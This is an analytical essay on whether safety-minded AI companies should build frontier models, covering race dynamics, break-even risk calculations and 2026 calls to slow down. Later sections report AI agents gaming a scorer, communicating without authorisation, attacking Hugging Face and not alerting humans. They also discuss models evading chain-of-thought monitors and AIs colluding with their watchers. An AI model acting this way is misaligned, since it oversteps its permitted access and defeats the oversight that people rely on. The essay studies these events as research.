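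Karnofsky compared the approach to campaigns against factory farming. Campaigners persuaded grocers and fast-food chains to buy only cage-free eggs, because the promise was fairly cheap and protests outside their doors were bad publicity. He thinks AI companies could adopt a long list of cheap measures in the same way. He accepts that only government policy could make the risk low, and says people who take his approach have to be comfortable with improving a situation that still won't be good.

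Amodei wrote in his November 2026 essay that he puts pressure on rivals by asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

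Amodei also concedes that this "race to the top" conflicts with caution. He says it works best for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. But "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify the acceleration if even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

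### Littering and tigers

According to Karnofsky, many people who object to his job imagine that AI companies face a coordination problem, in which every company would like to go more slowly but speeds up because it expects the others to. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Karnofsky agrees that joining in would be wrong if that were the situation. He compares it to littering. One piece of litter does little harm, but he accepts that you have a good reason not to drop it, because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do refrained.

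Karnofsky thinks the AI race is "not at all" like a prisoner's dilemma. He compares it to being attacked by tigers in the wilderness, where trying to kill them would not count as defecting. Too many people in the race, he argues, do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the danger, and others may be happy to accept a small chance of destroying the world for a chance at building the most successful business in history. He thinks Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worry stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take all the investment and a lot of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he thinks losing the worried people would make things worse overall.

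The comparison with killing a tiger leaves out the harm that joining the race can do. Killing a tiger leaves fewer tigers, but a company that builds a frontier model adds another dangerous system to the world and may show its rivals how to build theirs. The company is more like a villager who breeds a tamer tiger and hopes the neighbours will want tame ones too. Its plan could work, but only if its model really is safer and it doesn't lead too many others to start building their own.

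Wiblin suggested that the coordination problem may once have been real. In 2019 the main companies were OpenAI and DeepMind, with Anthropic following in 2021, and all of their leaders were fairly anxious about AI. If one company had slowed down then, the others might have followed. Karnofsky partly agreed, saying that if everyone who thinks like him had withdrawn ten years ago, the delay would have been bigger, though probably still moderate. But he thought the extra time would have been worth less then, because nobody was doing very much with it.

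In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about the 2023 calls for a pause, saying that the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to think technical researchers would have gained little from a delay, but it is less convincing about legislators, who could have used the time to write laws without dangerous models to experiment on.

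### How much extra danger a careful company can cause

Karnofsky gives no figures for the exchange he thinks is worthwhile, but a short calculation shows which ones matter. Let p be the danger of catastrophe if the careful company stays out. If it joins, development speeds up and rivals feel more pressure, so the danger without precautions rises to p'. The company wins with probability w, and its care then removes a share s of the danger. If a rival wins, the danger is still p'. The overall danger is therefore

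wp'(1 − s) + (1 − w)p' = p'(1 − ws)

Joining lowers the risk only if this is less than p.

Suppose p is 50%, the company has a 40% chance of winning, and its care would remove a third of the danger, as in the precaution model's results for a developer who believes the danger is 50%. Joining then helps only if p' is below 57.7%, which means the extra speed and pressure must add less than 7.7 percentage points to the danger. If care would remove only a tenth of the danger, the limit on p' falls to 52.1% and the margin to 2.1 points.

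Anyone who defends joining on these grounds must therefore be somewhat optimistic about what care can achieve, because if s is zero, any increase in danger makes joining harmful. But optimism about s is never enough alone. Even if the company's own AI would be perfectly safe, joining does harm at these odds if it raises the danger posed by rivals from 50% to more than 83%.

A low estimate of the overall danger, by contrast, does not help the case for joining. With the first set of figures, joining is justified if it raises the danger by less than about 15% of its original level, whether that level was 10% or 50%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely but believes that care would remove a third of the danger should favour joining, because joining could add at most five percentage points to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that care removes almost none of the danger.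 If it removes only 2% of a 95% danger, joining is justified only if it adds less than one point. Karnofsky's belief that modest efforts work, rather than his roughly even odds of success, could therefore justify building frontier models.

The formula leaves out the race to the top. Suppose rivals copy enough of the company's safety measures to remove a share r of the danger from their own AI. The overall danger is then p'(1 − ws − (1 − w)r). The table shows how high p' can go before joining does harm, if p is 50% and the company has a 40% chance of winning.

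| Danger removed if the company wins (s) | Danger removed if a rival wins (r) | Highest p' at which joining still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 50.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 52.1% |
| 33% | 0% | 57.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 55.6% |
| 33% | 10% | 62.0% |

Making rivals 10% safer widens the margin more than raising the company's own s from 10% to 20%, because a rival is more likely to win. This supports Karnofsky's emphasis on safety measures that are easy to adopt and spread to other companies. A careful company has a much weaker case for building frontier models if no other company imitates it.

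How far a company can bring powerful AI forward before it cancels out its own safety benefit depends on how much each year of delay would lower the danger. If a year would lower it by ten points, a company that removes a third of the danger cancels out that benefit by bringing powerful AI forward by about nine months. For a company that removes a tenth, the figure is two and a half months. But if a year would lower the danger by only one point, the first company could bring powerful AI forward by more than seven years and still do no harm on balance. Much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic should exist is about how much a year of delay would have lowered the danger in the company's early days.

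Karnofsky and Amodei both think a delay is worth much more now than before. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, each month of acceleration does more harm than it did in 2021, and an argument that justified founding Anthropic may no longer justify keeping it at the frontier. However, the company's chance of winning the race has also risen, which counts in favour of staying there.

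### What Anthropic's founders sped up

One critic argued on LessWrong in 2025 that the founders had accelerated AI twice, first at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. At OpenAI, Amodei and several future colleagues scaled up the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also published much of what rivals needed to do the same, including a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and held the founders responsible for removing most of the obstacles.

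Anthropic confirmed the basic history in 2023, when it wrote that several members of its founding team had developed the scaling laws and that the team had led the effort to train GPT-3. The claim about what would have happened otherwise is much harder to check. The critic argued that Google's executives did not invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT came out. But by April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google had trained PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. PaLM still came nearly two years after GPT-3, and GPT-3 may have prompted Google to build it. So "a few years" is possible, but it is a guess, as the critic acknowledged.

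An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong, and that the journalist Karen Hao, whose book supplied much of the history, was not a reliable source on the company. He said he had no time to respond in detail, but that he would have resigned and spoken out years ago if he agreed with the post. His reply is evidence that at least one insider sincerely disagrees, but readers cannot tell from it which claims are false.

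The critic and Karnofsky interpret RLHF in opposite ways. Amodei and others helped develop it before they founded Anthropic, and the critic blames it for making GPT models well behaved enough to sell. Karnofsky lists RLHF among the safety measures that have spread throughout the industry, though he acknowledges that some people think its popularity shows it was really a commercial innovation. Anthropic argued in 2023 that RLHF was safety research, partly because later techniques build on it and partly because it helps AI systems assist with alignment research. These claims can all be true. In the formula, RLHF probably raised both s and p', but nobody has measured by how much.

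Anthropic's early statements also led the critic to expect that it would not release models much more capable than its rivals'. The 2023 document says that Anthropic does not wish to advance the rate of AI progress, and that it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, but it does not quite promise what the critic expected. Another commenter reported that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, but employees told the commenter that this had never been an explicit commitment. Anthropic's position in the race has since changed completely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Amodei's company was winning. A company slightly behind the leaders adds much less to p' than one the others are trying to catch.

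Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another early investor, replied to the post. He corrected its claim that Sam Bankman-Fried took part in the first funding round, since Bankman-Fried's company bought its $500 million of non-voting shares later. Tallinn thought that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists without him. He conceded that having investors known for their concern about AI might have helped Anthropic recruit early on. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so that he has more to give if AI advances quickly. When he imagines a world in which he declined to invest, he does not find it obviously better.

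Tallinn called the criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, under which people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He cited Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest. Dai replied that he did not endorse using the theory here, because he suspected that very few people reason alike enough for one person's choice to determine another's. Karnofsky likewise says that his decisions have little or no correlation with those of other people in the race. But Dai had other reasons for declining. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour. The littering argument is therefore only one of several reasons for staying out, and Karnofsky's reply does not answer the others.

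Forum members also disagreed about how easily a company can replace someone who leaves. A defender of Anthropic argued that when worried people stay away, the main effect is to leave AI to people who worry less, and only secondarily to delay it. Others pointed out that breakthroughs had often come from a few people pursuing unpopular ideas. One of them doubted that somebody else would have had the idea for the first GPT model a month later if Alec Radford, who led the work on it, had chosen not to pursue it. A former machine-learning researcher who gave up capabilities work about ten years ago said he could not tell how much difference quitting had made. He said he might have sped OpenAI up by 2% just by asking good questions at lunch.

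A careful company helps only while it stays careful, so critics have also attacked how Anthropic is run. The 2025 post criticized the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the board, for choosing directors known for expanding technology companies, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix. It also said that nobody on the board provided independent oversight of safety and that the trust was short of members. The employee replied that by then every board seat was filled and the trust had four of its maximum of five trustees. The reply answers the complaint about vacancies but not the one about expertise. Another critic accepted that the trust has formal power over the board but doubted that it has much influence in practice.

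Influence over regulation is supposed to be one of the main benefits of being a frontier company, and critics say Anthropic has used it badly. Their clearest example is New York's RAISE bill, which required safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of the company's policy work, said in 2025 that the bill might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and was a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author answered that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. He also said courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations.

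The bill's author was right about smaller companies. Clark's other complaints, about vague definitions and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, are more debatable, though the bill's author noted that financial firms have the same deadline for cyberattacks. Anthropic has since become more willing to accept strict rules. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm.

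### Whether any calculation could justify it

Some critics think it is wrong to build such a system, whatever the result of the calculation. One argued on the same forum that nobody should race to build something that could well kill everyone, just as several other people's plans to murder Bob don't entitle anyone to murder him in a slightly less reliable way. This critic also judges rules by their consequences, and he thinks people do better by following firm rules because they are bad at calculating the effects of their actions, particularly when the stakes are high.

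A commenter who defended plans like Anthropic's, though not everything the company does, replied that Bob survives if nobody kills him, but other companies may build dangerous AI even if Anthropic refuses to. The critic answered that treating AI as inevitable lets every builder deny responsibility. Governments could still ban training runs above a certain size.

Karnofsky's tiger comparison works only if taking part reduces the danger, and the comparison to murdering Bob works only if taking part adds to it, so each assumes part of what it is meant to show. The case for a firm rule is stronger if people can't estimate the quantities in the break-even condition well enough to rely on them. To be justified, joining may have to add less than two to eight percentage points to the danger, while serious estimates of the danger differ by more than fifty. The calculation may still be useful, because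 only the difference between p and p' matters, and people can sometimes estimate a difference better than a total. But nobody has produced a convincing estimate of that difference.

The commenter who defended plans like Anthropic's also doubted that other companies would change much if Anthropic stopped. The critic disagreed, arguing that if Anthropic closed a multi-billion-dollar business because it feared causing human extinction, the public and the staff of rival companies would take the danger far more seriously. Karnofsky doubts that honesty changes much. He says he constantly tells people that the situation is terrifying and that he would probably support a pause if everyone thought as he does, with little effect. But listeners may discount a warning from somebody whose company is still building frontier models. Closing the company would be a far greater sacrifice than giving an interview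 and might therefore persuade more people, though Anthropic's researchers would then be free to work for its rivals.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours what would count against his claim about coordination, and the claim was tested fourteen months later. He said he would have "egg on my face" if everyone turned out to be secretly wishing for a slowdown, and that he would be astonished if that described Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the various people working on AI in China.

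In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic countries to coordinate limits on unchecked progress and seek agreements with authoritarian ones. His slogan linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies who shared his wish to slow down.

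Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let evaluators in. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but then said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

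Others opposed an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied it was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back.

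Karnofsky was therefore right about Zuckerberg and, as far as its government speaks for it, about China. He seems to have been partly wrong about Musk and more wrong about OpenAI. The endorsements are weak evidence, though, because a company gives up nothing by saying that everyone should slow down when nobody has yet done so. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan, and that Musk's company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Leading companies may also like a slowdown that keeps them ahead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not think the industry should police itself, least of all led by a man preparing to take his company public.

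The preferences of a few companies could still matter a lot. In the 2025 forum debate, a commenter estimated that if only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later. He thought everybody else was either not serious, pursuing dead ends or following the leaders. He cited o1, with which OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason through hard problems step by step. Many people had considered the method, but they invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. The heads of all three companies have now spoken in favour of pacing.

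Judging by Amodei's own figures, five to ten years looks too high. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, he puts American companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans could stop together for at most about a year before losing the lead, and Amodei hopes for one or two years. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on American work. Amodei seems to think they partly do, because he wants stricter controls on chips and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). But even one year is more than the slight slowing that Karnofsky expected, and at ten points a year it would exceed the whole margin in the break-even example.

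By early December 2026 the companies had agreed on some useful ways of checking one another's work, but they had not agreed to slow down. Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, called for measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. Mowshowitz says that the companies are doing good things here but are withholding some of the access they promised in order to protect their intellectual property. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for grading jailbreaks.

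Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may have been willing to slow down only if its competitors did too, which would be a coordination problem, but the releases also fit Karnofsky's view that most companies are simply determined to win.

In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of his proposed minimum. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, and argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. A company that does much less than it thinks everyone should do probably does so because of its rivals,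 as companies do in a coordination problem. Karnofsky's claim that the idea of a coordination problem explains "almost nothing" about AI risk is therefore too strong, at least for the company he works for.

A binding law is more likely with the new Democratic majority in Congress, according to Punto Informatico, but Trump could veto it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports on a much stricter proposal, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's rules, saying they would let the largest companies write the law and shut out everyone else.

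If the race is partly a coordination problem, Karnofsky's comparison with littering partly applies to it. A company in that position can stay in the race while offering to stop if the others do and campaigning for rules that bind them all. Karnofsky comes close to making such an offer when he says that a world of people like him would probably pause until developers could make a strong safety case. Amodei does not, because he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still object to an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. An employee who defends building frontier models on the grounds that others refuse to stop needs to know Amodei's answer, because the defence fails if the employee's own company would also refuse.

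## Whether the hopeful estimate is accurate, and whether accuracy settles the matter

Moderates have a simpler defence than any calculation about races, which is that people plan better with a true estimate than with a false one. If ordinary effort might be enough to prevent disaster, people should be told so. Moderates also argue that exaggeration backfires, because fewer people will listen to someone who has wrongly called disaster nearly certain.

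People who exaggerate a risk can lose credibility quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI disaster short of extinction has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, and that a campaigner says 80% while a calmer forecaster says 20%. After a quiet year, a listener who cannot tell which of them to trust should divide the odds in the campaigner's favour by four, and four years in five will be quiet. If the true chance were 80%, the calmer forecaster would lose credibility just as quickly. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

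Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, believes the AI debate has already suffered in this way. He writes that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In his account, they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he thinks made a backlash inevitable. There was a backlash, but its cause is harder to establish. Rules that cost companies money attract opposition however their supporters argue for them, and Soares drew the opposite lesson from the failure of SB 1047, that politicians had heard too little about extinction.

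Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours about a similar risk to credibility. Many people in AI safety were briefly extremely excited about having governments license AI developers. He thinks Anthropic's support would not have brought licensing about and would have badly damaged the company's credibility. This is a point about tactics, since licensing might have been the right policy regardless of how officials reacted. By November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was himself asking for a law that could stop companies from training some models, a demand that would have embarrassed a company in 2023.

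Neither side defends lying. Yudkowsky rejected it in 2022, and Amodei says we must face the situation "without illusions". Karnofsky even said in the interview that people who try to frighten others into supporting strict international rules are doing good, and that he hopes they succeed, though he finds some of them ineffective.

The current dispute is about emphasis and framing. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* (2026). In 2023, Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding takeover at more than 10%. Hubinger's figure sounds like a warning and Karnofsky's like reassurance, but someone who thinks the odds are about even could truthfully give either. The speaker's choice of figure still influences what the audience will remember.

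In a footnote to his 2023 argument, Karnofsky wrote that putting a community's reasoning above everything else has real downsides, because it can spread dangerous information, help people with bad aims, or put off people who might have been useful. He called harm to a community's reasoning a very strong argument against doing something, but reluctantly declined to treat it as decisive. A critic can use this concession against him by arguing that, since such harm does not automatically rule out an action, the benefit of giving people an accurate estimate does not automatically justify publishing it.

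### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky called "luck could be enough" the strong default, partly because takeover is a fairly specific event. But a specific event can still be likely if most paths lead to it. Soares has argued to him that an AI either never reaches human-level intelligence or acquires power-seeking motives on the way. If that is right, most paths to very capable AI produce those motives. Karnofsky says he did not understand Soares's reasoning, and that he has tried hard to understand Yudkowsky's similar view and failed. Not understanding an argument is a fair reason not to accept it, but it is only weak evidence that the argument is wrong.

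The reader who objected in 2023 that inventors rarely foresee the effects of their technology agreed that the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, but did not think the default was strong. The reader argued that technology keeps creating problems faster than people learn to fix them, partly because the people involved have bad incentives, and that the "right" starting point, before anybody looks at the details of AI, is therefore at least moderate pessimism. The reader was unsure how far this differed from Karnofsky's position.

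History gives some support to both of them. The makers of social media and processed food did not foresee or prevent much of the harm, but civilisation survived their products. Karnofsky made the same point to Wiblin about the industrial revolution. Someone could have listed many ways for it to go wrong, and some of them happened, but none ended civilisation. But people can only look back on a past that humanity survived, so they would find a record without extinctions whether such disasters were improbable or humanity had been lucky.

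Other commenters instead made a comparison with the species that lived alongside humans as humans became intelligent. Housecats have done well, rats and raccoons have managed, whales nearly died out before people began to protect them, and passenger pigeons are extinct. Chickens and pigs are numerous, but most live badly. The person who wrote most of this list called it a low-quality starting point, and it does not give a numerical estimate. Another commenter objected to a related argument on the grounds that anyone can choose whichever comparison suits them.

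Karnofsky makes a separate historical argument about the stage after people have built some safe systems. He said in the interview that if 90% or even 70% of the resources are on the good side, that side usually wins. Police accept many constraints that criminals ignore, yet most countries he has in mind still have a fairly good rule of law. He knows of few cases in which a small, destructive minority brought down a civilisation because attack was easier than defence. Wiblin replied that engineered diseases might be such a case, that one reckless developer might leap far ahead, and that countries might give AI control of weapons sooner than they wanted to because their rivals were doing so. Karnofsky agreed that these were possible, but not that they were the most likely outcome. His argument may well be right, but it doesn't settle what happens in the first stage, because it assumes that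 most of the powerful AI is already on the good side.

The phrase "burden of proof" also covers two questions: what to believe before hearing the detailed arguments, and who must provide evidence before a company may go ahead. Karnofsky's default concerns the first. He wants governments to regulate AI somewhat as they regulate medicines, and he can consistently say both that doom is unproven and that developers should have to prove their models safe. A critic who thinks his default gives companies permission to build needs evidence that people at those companies confuse the two questions, though such confusion is plausible.

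### How Karnofsky's odds changed

Karnofsky's published figures seem to rise from 10% to 50% in just over two years, but most of that rise may come from a change in the question.

| Date | What he was judging | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Avoiding AI takeover if the safety field barely grows and has no surprising insights | More than 10% |
| July 2025 | A happy ending even if humanity handles AI very badly | "Probably"; roughly even odds in the written summary |
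| July 2025 | A good outcome if most AI resources are on the good side | Better than even |
| July 2025 | How well humanity is handling AI, out of ten | Close to 0 |

The 2023 figure was a minimum, so Karnofsky could have given it while privately believing the true figure was 50%. It also covered only AI takeover, while the later judgment seems to include other failures, such as a person using AI to seize power. The roughly even odds come from the summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview. In the interview itself, Karnofsky was a little more hopeful. He said there would probably be a happy ending even if people did a horrible job, though he called this a subjective guess. He also said he did not know whether a happy ending was easier to imagine overall than a sad one. All of these estimates are rough.

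His change of mind is clearer in his memo "Less Dignity, More Hope". He wrote it around the beginning of 2025 and shared it with acquaintances, including Wiblin, but did not publish it.

He used "less dignity" to mean that the world had responded worse than he had hoped. In 2023 the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton said publicly that they were very worried, the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction, and Britain held an international summit. It looked as if governments would take the danger seriously. Then moderate attempts at regulation met what he called "incredible hostility". When he discussed the memo in July, he added that American politicians had since tried to suspend state rules on AI without passing federal ones, and that Elon Musk's company had suffered few apparent consequences after its Grok model began calling itself "MechaHitler".

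The hope came mainly from the pace of progress. Older accounts of AI, including a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used a chart that placed a bird, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein along a line of increasing intelligence. The last two were almost side by side, which implied that AI would quickly pass through the human range. Karnofsky calls the chart "just falsified". By his reckoning, AI was at the level of the bird no earlier than GPT-2, around 2019, and had clearly passed the village idiot by GPT-4 in 2023. That had given researchers two and a half years so far to study models clever enough to show early versions of the problems but not to hide them all or take over.

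In the memo, Karnofsky also imagined himself as an AI that wanted to seize power while three other AIs watched him and someone probed his brain, even if only somewhat effectively. He thought he would feel his cause was pretty hopeless. A sufficiently superhuman system might escape such controls and collude with the AIs watching it, but he expected that to happen only far above human level, after people had got a great deal of useful work out of weaker systems.

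### Training and the signs of power-seeking

In 2023, Karnofsky found it reassuring that reinforcement learning was a small part of training. By July 2025, he and Wiblin both took it for granted that it was a large and growing part.

He replied that the training had turned out milder than he had feared. Years earlier he had expected companies to give a model an open-ended goal such as making money, leave it alone for a long time, and reward it according to the result. Such a model might learn that it did better by deceiving people and piling up resources. Instead, companies mostly rewarded models for short tasks with easily checked results, especially in programming. He compared open-ended training to natural selection, which gave our ancestors a lifetime to succeed by any means. He thought training on short tasks was more like a career as a software engineer, where a person may learn to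 cheat and play office politics but seldom learns to want to rule the world.

This difference matters a lot to his estimate, which he admitted was uncertain. He did not know whether short tasks would remain enough, and thought they might stretch to days while staying within areas such as coding and AI research. He also saw a high chance that companies would eventually train models in ways that encouraged power-seeking.

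He also thought there was little direct evidence of power-seeking. Models cheated on coding tasks, and some did odd things in tests to avoid being shut down, but he was unsure what the shutdown behavior meant. He had not seen deployed models try to set up copies of themselves that nobody could shut down, or move money into their own accounts. He thought they were still too unreliable to be hiding such attempts.

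A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated for six days at OpenAI and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

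The agents were working on security exercises, and many had one that was impossible to complete as intended. They looked for other ways to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that this was outside the task, and some raised ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of those active on the shared message board when the attack took off soon joined in, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

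Most of what Karnofsky had not seen in 2025 is also absent from this account. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, and some accepted the end of their own run to get information for the others, which is the opposite of resisting shutdown. Their tasks were also well defined, as he had predicted. But his comparison with the software engineer looks weaker. He had said that an AI might learn to fake a sign of success without learning to seek power more widely, and that nobody knew how such habits would generalise. Here they generalised from faking a result to breaking into another company over several days, with hundreds of agents dividing the work. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 66 also showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. That is at least a step towards gathering resources because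 they may prove useful.

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check that classification carefully, and they did much of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report includes a note about any removal that was important to their conclusions.

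The cause also remains uncertain. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If agents that did so scored better, reinforcement learning may have rewarded the habit, but this is conjecture. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in some cases, which could explain the co-operation more innocently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. We would learn more about Karnofsky's estimate from those answers than from further details of the attack.

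The agents' notes also bear on an old argument about human values in the comments on his 2023 post. One reader had argued that models learn what people value quite easily from ordinary text, because people write about it all the time. Another answered that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, and that models trained on human writing also absorb ambition and competitiveness. The notes fit the second reader's point, because the agents could state the rule they were breaking but continued anyway.

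### What supervisors can still see

Karnofsky's picture of the hopeless captive depends on effective monitoring. One of the main ways to monitor current models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues signed a mid-2025 paper calling this a valuable but "fragile" way to supervise AI agents.

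Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable, by OpenAI's account. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought, compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could get past the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

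Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers of a network repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts feared the precedent more than Astra itself, since other companies might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead an effort to set a common industry standard. If such a standard fails, Karnofsky's plan loses one of the easy measures it depends on, though direct study of a model's internal workings might replace it.

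OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This supports Karnofsky's view, but it is the company's own result, and the comparison is with a model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Weaker monitoring also makes good results harder to interpret. If a monitor used to catch 90% of violations and now catches 45%, a model that misbehaves as often as before will appear to commit half as many violations. OpenAI's tests may not depend on reading the chain of thought, so the improvement could be entirely real.

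According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the outside evaluator METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique by the pseudonymous forum member CA23 (2026), credits the company with models that are obviously less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's. Karnofsky would expect current models to pose a low risk, but so would most pessimists, since they mainly fear much more capable systems.

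### Whether AI can do the alignment research

The most direct support for Karnofsky's view since 2023 concerns the second stage of his plan, in which people use safe AI systems to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure in a model, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's general ability. The gains carried over to a benchmark not used in the work, to audits that used longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the AI systems initial ideas from experienced humans did not improve their results.

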